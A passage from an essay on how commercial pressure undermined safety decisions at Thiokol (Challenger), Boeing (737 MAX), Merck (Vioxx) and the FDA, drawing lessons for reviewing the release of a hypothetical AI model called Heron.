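Thiokol depended on NASA for a contract worth an estimated $800 million when the company won it. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers that NASA might give the work to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the O-ring problem soon. The commission concluded that the managers reversed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer." Mason said the remarks by Hardy and Mulloy had made little difference to him.

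A destroyed shuttle would have hurt Thiokol far more than a delay. But the accident was only a possibility, and opposing the launch was certain to annoy NASA, its customer, that night.

### The flights missing from the comparison

The people on the call compared temperatures only for flights on which O-rings in these joints had been damaged. The temperatures for those seven flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. They showed no clear pattern, so it seemed reasonable to doubt that cold made much difference.

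They left out the flights with no damage, and the pattern becomes obvious once these are included:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

The boosters from one of the warmer flights sank, so only 23 of the 24 flights have results. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 250. Anyone on the call with the full list could have made this comparison in a few minutes, but the Rogers Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had.

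In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the data from those 23 flights to estimate the risk. The University of Waterloo has since used the introduction to their paper to teach students about the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. Each shuttle had six of these joints, three on each booster. The statisticians related the number of damaged rings on each flight to the temperature with a logistic regression:

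log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × temperature

Here p is the probability that a given ring suffers damage, and a and b are the values that best fit the flight data. The formula keeps p between 0 and 1, and if b is negative, the risk rises as the temperature falls. The statisticians also ran a version that used only whether each flight had any damage. Both versions gave strong evidence that temperature mattered.

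Most of the damaged O-rings still sealed, so the paper separately estimates the chance of a catastrophic failure. The chance was at least 13% at 31°F. Delaying the launch until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2%.

The 13% estimate is uncertain because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of that temperature, so the model had to extrapolate. But even a much lower risk would have justified waiting. The 2% estimate for the warmer day is also alarming, since at 24 flights a year it would mean losing a shuttle about every two years.

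If the risk was 13%, Challenger was likely to survive the launch. If it had returned safely, NASA and Thiokol might have taken that as evidence that the O-rings worked in freezing weather.

### Diane Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* that this kind of learning from success had been going on for years. At first, nobody expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, gas burned away 0.053 inches of one. Engineers later calculated that the loss could not exceed 0.090 inches and found that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so they accepted the damage. In April 1985 a ring in another type of joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Mulloy imposed a formal launch constraint, meant to stop flights until the problem was resolved or explained, and then waived it for six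 flights in a row.

Each time engineers found damage, they studied it, declared it acceptable and launched again. They judged new damage against what they had accepted before, so their standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Hond (2025) explains in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

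On this view, the managers did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the book, reports Vaughan's finding that no rules were broken. She first took some of the managers' actions for violations, then discovered that they complied with NASA's own rules (Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She also blamed what she called structural secrecy, the way information fails to pass between layers of an organisation, and saw the same causes behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 (NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006)).

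The dissenters' behaviour supports her. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly at normal temperatures. Seven weeks before the accident, McDonald had asked NASA to stop tracking the O-ring damage as an open problem, although Thiokol had not fixed it. The colleague who proposed this told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it."

### The case against the managers

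Vaughan's claim about the rules is open to challenge. The Rogers Commission found that NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and that they had not reported the O-ring constraint. Managers may have thought they were following normal practice, but if so, their practice had drifted from the written rule.

Boisjoly put more of the blame on the people who made the decision. He accepted that managers have the right to overrule engineers, but thought these managers had acted under heavy pressure to launch. He had warned Lund in writing six months earlier that a joint failure could kill the crew. After the accident, he wrote in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that people on the ground have a duty to assess and minimise risk, and that neither organisation had adequately changed its approach. NASA did reform its safety organisation, though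 the loss of Columbia raised doubts about how much had changed.

Normalization explains the years of flying with damaged seals better than it explains the decision on the night of 27 January. By then Thiokol's engineers no longer considered the risk normal, at least in cold weather, and had told their managers and NASA so. Normalization may explain why Mulloy found their argument unconvincing. It is a weaker excuse for Thiokol's managers, who had heard the objections in person and still sent NASA a recommendation that did not mention them. Mulloy and Reinartz could also have told Aldrich about the dispute when they telephoned him about the ships.

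## The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing employees questioned the software that later contributed to two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. As with the O-rings, their doubts did not reach the officials who could have stopped the aircraft, in this case at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA, the US regulator, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own staff.

Most of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Some of its conclusions go further than its evidence, but much of that evidence is Boeing's own emails, minutes and presentations.

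### A promise to the airlines

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an airliner with new engines and up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees he did not expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. He preferred to build a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

Boeing changed its mind within months. In the spring of 2011, the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, reportedly called Boeing's chief executive to say he was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. In July, American ordered 260 Airbuses and committed to 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally launched. An industry analyst estimated that re-engining the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

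Airlines would save more if their 737 pilots could switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. Boeing made it a design objective that the FAA would require only "Level B" training, which pilots can do on a computer. Under a contract from December 2011, Boeing had to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

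The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the rebate would have taken about 7 or 8% of the profit on each Southwest aircraft. Boeing could have afforded that, but it had made the same promise to other customers. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided on the training, Boeing announced in a press release that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course.

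### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low on the ground, and the MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier models, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

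MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, appeared too high. The MAX had a sensor for this on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor wrongly gave a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight and could do so again after the pilot corrected it.

Suppose a given sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. A fleet that makes 2,000 flights a day would then have a false activation about every seven weeks. If MCAS acted only when both sensors agreed, and they failed independently, a false activation would happen on one flight in 10 billion.

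In March 2016, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the stabiliser further at low speed. The aircraft needed this change to meet the FAA's requirements for handling near a stall, when the wings lose lift. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved it. Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Heron's reviewers would make the same mistake if they approved a much more capable version of the model based on the old test report.

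### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified employees of the manufacturer, who often know the aircraft better than any FAA official. At Boeing, these employees were called authorized representatives. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX, or 32%. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. Delegation should have left the FAA free to examine new or safety-critical designs itself, but Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, and the FAA did not correct this.

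In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 people took part, and 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Of that group, 80% had experienced it more than once. The survey also found that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules, and confusion between their duties to the FAA and to Boeing.

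The survey measured the representatives' perceptions, and its percentages are not specific to the MAX or to MCAS. But Boeing ran it at the height of the MAX's certification, so the company had a timely warning. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive until December 2019, told the committee that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That figure offers little reassurance, because nearly a third of respondents feared the consequences of reporting it.

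According to the House committee, FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour, including in a dispute over the MAX's rudder cables.

### What Boeing knew and the FAA did not

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about it. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents.

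In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, if they emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan.

Boeing's engineers later raised the two most important faults. In December 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative again raised the danger of false readings, but colleagues discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot might fight the system and over time end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Normalization of deviance cannot explain this reply,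 because MCAS had no record of safe passenger flights that could have made the fault look acceptable.

Teal told investigators that when he approved the stronger MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, although none of them formally reported to him. His approval therefore gave little protection against these dangers.

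Hours after that approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials responsible did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted Level B training, which it estimated would take about two hours.

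A year later Boeing discovered that an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. It planned to fix the alert in 2020, and an authorized representative agreed to the delay. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash, when it had already delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. It blamed its software supplier, but it had missed the problem when it tested the software itself in 2015.

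### A safety feature refused

Concerns about cost and pilot training were most explicit in the dispute over synthetic airspeed, a backup that estimates an aircraft's speed from other data when the usual instruments fail. Boeing had already installed it on the larger 787. In February 2013 a technical pilot warned that making it standard on the MAX would "likely jeopardize the Program directive" on Level B training. An engineer later complained that managers had rejected the idea three times because of cost and training.

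Leverkuhn said he had not heard of the proposal until newspapers reported it. He said Boeing sometimes refused changes because of schedule or cost, or because the aircraft did not need them.

The committee thought synthetic airspeed might have given the first crew another clue that a sensor had failed. But the pilots in the second crash diagnosed the problem without it and still could not save the aircraft. Boeing's refusal to add it is therefore good evidence of how the company weighed a safety feature against cost and training, but weak evidence of what caused the crashes.

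### The two crashes

The committee summarises Indonesia's final accident report and Ethiopia's interim one, which describe similar failures. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic replaced a sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Bali. The new sensor gave false readings, and on the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had cut the power.

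The next crew took off on 29 October without this information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people.

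The flight to Jakarta partly supports Boeing's assumption that pilots could deal with a false activation, but its crew needed a third person to recognise the problem. The repair and the incomplete log also contributed to the Lion Air accident. But such mistakes happen at every airline, which is a strong reason not to let one faulty sensor endanger an aircraft.

### Why the MAX kept flying after the first crash

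In early November 2018, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with a false sensor reading. Neither set of instructions named MCAS, and FAA staff had deleted a reference to it from their draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that, if MCAS was not fixed, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding them. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told investigators a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

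Officials may have thought the risk acceptable for a short time. If 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of another crash during a six-month wait for new software would be about one in five. The chance would be lower at first because only a few hundred MAXs were flying. But one had already crashed within 17 months of the model entering service, so the FAA had reason to suspect the danger was higher than average from the start.

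The burden of proof had also shifted, as it did for Thiokol's engineers. Boeing had to show that the MAX met the rules before the FAA would certify it, but after the Lion Air crash, the FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was unsafe before it would act. An internal FAA review, still in draft in February 2019, found that Boeing had complied with the regulations and that no corrective action was required.

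Boeing argued in January 2019 that pilots needed only printed material about MCAS, the lowest level of training. On 1 March, nine days before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA warned that this might not be enough. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted, and the aircraft was still out of service 18 months later. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and not to activate repeatedly. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training, which it had spent years trying to avoid.

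### How far commercial pressure explains the failures

Investigators documented the Southwest rebate, the 2013 plan to play down MCAS, and the warning that synthetic airspeed would endanger Level B training. They also learned that senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator" but acknowledged that it reminded staff of the schedule. After the MAX's first flight, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options as thanks for keeping to the schedule.

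The House committee inferred from this evidence that Boeing's leaders had put production ahead of safety. The inference is strongest for pilot training, because Boeing's records link decisions about MCAS to training and cost. It is weaker for the decision to use a single sensor, because the 2013 minutes concern how to describe MCAS, not how to build it. Engineers could have chosen one sensor without considering cost if they wrongly believed that any pilot would react within four seconds.

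The evidence about the factory is even weaker. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the MAX, warned that employees were exhausted and asked Boeing to stop the production line. He testified that he told the head of the 737 programme the military would stop in such circumstances, and that the head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing did not slow production, which supports Pierson's account of the pressure, but the committee found no evidence that the production problems he identified contributed to either crash.

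Muilenburg acknowledged "competitive pressures every day" but said they never took priority over safety. Boeing's main defence was that the MAX complied with FAA regulations, and the FAA's draft review supports that claim. But a company can comply with the rules and still withhold a test result that any regulator would want.

### The criminal case

Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, was the only person prosecutors charged over the MAX. He had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual and boasted to a colleague of saving Boeing "a sick amount" of money by talking airlines out of simulator training. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that engineers had not told him MCAS had been made stronger. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022, but the verdict did not decide whether others at Boeing misled the FAA.

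Prosecutors separately charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but in 2021 they agreed to defer the case. In May 2025 they agreed not to prosecute, and Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and may choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor warned that the deal would not ensure the safety of the flying public, but concluded that he could not refuse the dismissal just because he disagreed with the government, according to ArcaMax.

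Victims' families appealed, and on 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights. The ruling lets Boeing avoid prosecution as long as it keeps to the agreement (ch-aviation). The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called an earlier challenge premature in 2023 and now said the families were too late. In April the families asked the full court to review the decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

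The civil cases have continued. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reported that payments from a separate $444.5 million fund for the estates of all 346 victims were set to begin in September, an average of about $1.3 million per victim.

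## Merck and Vioxx

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx on 20 May 1999. The drug earned Merck more than $2.5 billion a year (Berman, 2021, *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*). Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, more than four years after one of the company's own trials recorded about five times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on an older drug. By comparison, Boeing's 737 MAX kept flying for four and a half months after its first crash.

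Many of Merck's internal records became public only because patients and their families sued. The archive runs to 20 million pages, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*. Several researchers who studied these records had worked for the plaintiffs' lawyers, so their findings need checking against Merck's replies.

### What the FDA approved in 1999

Older painkillers such as naproxen can make the stomach bleed, and Merck hoped that Vioxx would not. Vioxx blocked an enzyme called COX-2. *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system* recounts that early studies suggested blocking COX-2 also lowered the body's output of prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and discourages clots. Vioxx did not block a related enzyme, COX-1, which helps blood to clot, so researchers worried that the drug would make heart attacks and strokes more likely.

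Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, defended the company in a letter replying to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007), a critical article in a medical journal. He wrote that Merck had sent the FDA results from about 60 trials with some 10,000 patients, which showed no statistically significant increase in clots. He added that Merck had given the FDA the prostacyclin study and had arranged for outside experts to judge every suspected heart problem in its later trials without knowing which drug the patient had taken.

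The article's writers, who had all advised plaintiffs' lawyers, answered that Merck had left out the outside researchers' main conclusion about prostacyclin. They also quoted an FDA review that reported what seemed to be more clotting among Vioxx patients in six-week studies. Even so, the case against Vioxx in 1999 was a plausible theory and a weak signal. The approval was defensible, as long as somebody then looked hard for heart attacks.

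### The VIGOR trial

Merck's next large trial, VIGOR, compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took a standard dose of naproxen, and half took 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. The researchers followed them for a median of nine months, mainly to count stomach and upper gut problems. The table gives the gut results from *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues) and the full count of heart attacks, which emerged later.

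| Patients who had | Vioxx (4,047 patients) | Naproxen (4,029 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed upper gut event | 56 | 121 |
| A perforation, an obstruction or severe bleeding | 16 | 37 |
| A heart attack | 20 | 4 |

As Merck had hoped, the Vioxx group had 21 fewer of the most dangerous gut events. But it also had 16 more heart attacks, which cancelled out much of that benefit. Death rates were similar in the two groups.

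Merck attributed the difference to naproxen, which it said protected the heart much as aspirin does, by stopping platelets (the cell fragments that start a clot) from sticking together. VIGOR could not confirm or refute this because nobody in the trial took a placebo. If similar patients on neither drug would have had 20 heart attacks, then naproxen prevented 16 and Vioxx caused none. The trial would have produced the same numbers if those patients would have had only four, but in that case Vioxx caused 16.

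Merck's theory could also be right only if naproxen prevented four in five heart attacks, a very large effect. Shari Targum, an FDA medical officer, pointed out in February 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the theory. She added that naproxen would be the preferred drug for heart safety whatever the explanation for the difference in risk.

Merck could have tested the theory by comparing Vioxx with a placebo in a trial long enough to count heart attacks. Giving people with painful arthritis a placebo for a year or more would have been hard to justify, but Merck could use volunteers who did not need a painkiller, and it was already running such trials for other purposes.

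Merck did act on VIGOR in one respect, by telling the doctors running its other trials to let patients take low-dose aspirin. This gave trial volunteers some protection in 2000, but the public waited almost two more years for a warning on the label.

The safety board for the VIGOR trial had no heart specialist, although researchers had suspected a heart risk before the trial began. Mayer described the board's members as rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, and called this a suitable mix for a stomach study.

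### The missing heart attacks

When the New England Journal of Medicine published VIGOR in November 2000, the paper included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. It gave percentages but no counts. It also described the risk with naproxen as 0.2 times the risk with Vioxx, which makes it harder to see that the risk with Vioxx was about five times as high. For stomach problems, the paper did the reverse and gave the risk with Vioxx relative to naproxen. Berman argues that a careful editor should have noticed this.

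Five years later, the journal's editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three missing heart attacks by 5 July 2000, while they could still revise it. Someone had also deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it. The editors asked for a correction.

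Merck argued in its defence that the three cases came after the paper's data cut-off, and that it had presented them at a public FDA meeting in February 2001. Mayer noted that the journal's editor had known about them since 2001. The editors agreed, but said that until November 2005 they had believed the authors learned of the cases too late to include them.

Even without the missing cases, the paper showed a striking difference of 17 heart attacks against 4. The omission mattered more for patients who had no heart condition that called for aspirin. The paper reported no significant difference among them, which suggested that the danger was confined to people who should have been taking aspirin anyway. Patients without such a condition had 9 heart attacks against 4 when the missing cases were left out, and 12 against 4 when they were included. Even the larger difference fell just short of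 statistical significance, but with so few cases that is weak evidence of safety.

### Twenty-two months to change a label

Merck submitted the VIGOR trial to the FDA in June 2000, seeking permission to remove the stomach warnings from Vioxx's label and to sell the drug for rheumatoid arthritis. An FDA advisory committee discussed the trial in February 2001 and voted in favour of telling doctors about the heart findings. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that warnings about heart attacks and strokes appeared on the label in April 2002, 22 months after the submission.

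At the time, the FDA could not order the maker of an approved drug to change its label, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck. A slow negotiation did not hurt Merck, because it could keep selling Vioxx under the old label. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that the FDA did not ask for more clinical safety tests, although scientists urged it to.

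Merck meanwhile told the public that the drug was safe. On 22 May 2001 it issued a press release headed "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Vioxx". The FDA later criticised Merck for the release in a warning letter, according to Beasley Allen, a plaintiffs' law firm. Company documents show that Merck also gave its sales staff a "Cardiovascular Card" to show doctors. The card made Vioxx look 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs and did not mention VIGOR.

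### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

By then Merck had evidence from placebo-controlled trials testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. In April 2001 one of its statisticians compared the deaths in two of these trials. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compares this analysis with the figures Merck sent to the FDA three months later.

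| Deaths reported | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 |
| Report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 |

After adjusting for age and sex, the statistician found that the risk of death was three times as high on Vioxx, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.55 to 5.77. The figures differ because Merck changed how it counted deaths. The internal analysis followed patients even after they stopped taking their pills. For the larger trial, the report to the FDA apparently left out anyone who died more than 14 days after stopping. If a man on Vioxx developed chest pains, stopped taking it and died of a heart attack a month later, the internal analysis would count his death but the report to the FDA would not.

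The FDA still noticed the excess deaths in one trial. In December 2001 it asked Merck whether the safety board and ethics committees overseeing the other trial, which was still running, knew about the deaths and considered it ethical to continue. Merck replied that the differences were small and most likely due to chance. It had not told the ethics committees, and the ongoing trial had no safety board.

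The trial ran for about two more years, during which 20 more patients died on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. The FDA received the full data in 2003. Kronmal was a paid expert for the plaintiffs, which is a reason to be cautious about the judgement that a safety board would have stopped the trial early. His role matters less for the April 2001 figures, which came from Merck's own statistician.

### Marketing and trial design

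The plaintiffs' documents include older e-mails about trial design. In February 1997 a Merck employee warned that a proposed trial would produce more blood clots and "kill [the] drug". Alise Reicin, who later co-wrote the VIGOR paper, suggested excluding people with a high heart risk so that a difference "would not be evident", according to Vioxx Plaintiffs News Center's *Most Recent Vioxx Study Shows Merck Will Need More Than Courtroom Theatrics* (2005). This source is partisan and quotes fragments. There are good ethical reasons to exclude such people from a risky trial, but the reason quoted here is about what the results would show.

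Another trial, ADVANTAGE, compared Vioxx with naproxen in 5,557 people over 12 weeks. A 2008 study of internal documents, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found that Merck's marketing division designed the trial, handled its data and hid its own role from patients, doctors and ethics committees. Merck then tracked how many Vioxx prescriptions the participating doctors wrote. Staff routinely called ADVANTAGE a "seeding trial", one meant to get doctors into the habit of prescribing a drug. The German drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief quotes one employee as adding, "But let's not call it that in our internal documents".

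Merck disputed the study. Jonathan Edelman, a head of scientific affairs at the company, said that ADVANTAGE had scientific objectives and that the critics had relied on a limited selection of documents, according to MM+M. He also said they had failed to distinguish Merck's research staff from its marketing staff. Edelman may be partly right about the objectives, since a trial can serve both science and sales, but the published paper omitted some of the deaths in the trial. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had written the first draft and that he "went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me", according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. Like the OpenAI directors who depended on Altman's summaries, Lisse had put his name to conclusions he was poorly placed to check.

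### APPROVe and the withdrawal

APPROVe, the trial that ended the argument over Vioxx, tested whether three years of treatment would stop bowel polyps from returning. The researchers had also planned to assess heart safety. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 1,287 people were given 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 were given a placebo.

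Clotting events such as heart attacks and strokes occurred in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Naproxen could not explain the difference this time, because the trial compared Vioxx with placebo. An outside safety board and the steering committee recommended stopping the trial two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on the day the trial stopped.

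The researchers reported that the risk rose only after 18 months, which would have reassured people who took Vioxx briefly. But they had not planned this comparison in advance, and critics found flaws in the statistics. MDedge's *Merck trial confirms Vioxx's CV toxicity* reports that a later follow-up, lasting at least a year after treatment stopped, found 76 clotting events among patients who had taken Vioxx and 46 among those who had not.

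### The harm and the settlement

Estimates of the harm in the United States vary widely. Berman cites a 2004 news report that an FDA study had linked Vioxx to 27,785 heart attacks and deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* attributes to Graham and colleagues an estimate of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal.

Nobody can say precisely how much harm Vioxx did, partly because APPROVe's estimate of the risk has a wide confidence interval. People on placebo had 0.78 clotting events per 100 patient-years. If a million people took Vioxx for a year and the relative risk was 1.92, they would have about 7,200 extra events. The confidence interval puts the number anywhere from about 1,500 to about 16,500. Estimates of deaths are even less certain, since ten people died in each group in APPROVe, while the Alzheimer's trials recorded many more deaths on Vioxx than on placebo.

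Mayer wrote that Merck had won more than two-thirds of the cases that juries had decided by early 2007. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits, according to Fierce Pharma's *JAMA*. At $2.5 billion a year, Vioxx would have brought in about $4.6 billion during the 22 months before the label changed. The comparison suggests that even a very large settlement may do little to discourage delay, although sales are not profit and an earlier warning would not have ended them.

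### Deciding again after the launch

Merck's general defence is that it studied the heart risk openly and acted on the evidence it had. This is convincing for 1999 and for September 2004, when it withdrew Vioxx promptly, but much less so for the years between. Merck and the FDA had the VIGOR results in 2000, and Merck had its internal count of deaths in 2001, yet the drug stayed on the market each time. Approval deadlines can distort a regulator's first decision, but they do not explain the later decisions to keep selling Vioxx.

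Once Vioxx was approved, it could stay on sale without anyone making a new decision. The burden of proof fell on the drug's critics, as it did on those who wanted to ground the 737 MAX, and Merck held much of the evidence they needed. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004) called for established processes to follow up suspicions about an approved drug.

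If Vioxx's approval had been reconsidered in 2000, the drug could still have stayed on the market. Bombardier and colleagues cited an estimate that older painkillers killed 16,500 Americans a year through stomach damage, so removing Vioxx would also have put patients at risk. Maarten Boers, a rheumatologist who had advised two other drug companies, argued even in hindsight that the evidence did not justify withdrawal. But Merck could have immediately added a warning, stopped advertising to the public, advised heart patients against the drug and started a trial designed to settle whether it caused heart attacks.

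Reviewers must therefore be able to reopen a release decision. Heron's reviewers could have their approval expire after six months, or as soon as monitoring found an unexpected harm, unless they renewed it. The company would then have to argue again that Heron was safe enough, this time with evidence from real use. Someone who had not approved the launch should lead the second review, because the first reviewers would have to admit a mistake to change their decision. The new leader should also see the raw incident counts, since a summary could leave out users who had trouble with Heron and stopped using it, as Merck's report left out patients who had stopped taking their pills.

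## Drug approvals near deadlines and over reviewers' objections

The FDA approved more than 3,300 drug applications between January 1980 and September 2016. That is far more than the number of release decisions any AI company has made, and enough to study how often approvals made close to a deadline turn out badly. Researchers have done this several times and still disagree about the answer. In other cases, the FDA's reviewers finished their work and advised against approval, but a senior official overruled them.

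### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

In 1937 a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed 107 people, and the following year Congress required companies to send the FDA proof that a new drug was safe. They did not have to prove that it worked, according to the National Academies' *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007). The FDA had 60 days to reject an application (UChicago Medicine, *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*). If it did nothing within that time, the company could start selling the drug. Under a similar rule, Heron would go on sale on the 61st day unless a reviewer had objected in time.

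In 1960 the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. The application was one of Frances Kelsey's first assignments as an FDA medical officer. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*.

Kelsey thought the company's evidence was poor, and she kept rejecting the material it sent as proof. In WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), FDA historian John Swann explains that the agency could restart the 60 days if it needed more information, which happened several times because Kelsey kept asking for evidence.

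About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, according to the FDA. Kelsey did not know about these when she first refused to approve the drug. She refused because the company had not shown it to be safe. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers failed to treat a similar lack of evidence as a reason to wait. If thalidomide had proved harmless, many people would probably have remembered Kelsey as an obstructive official.

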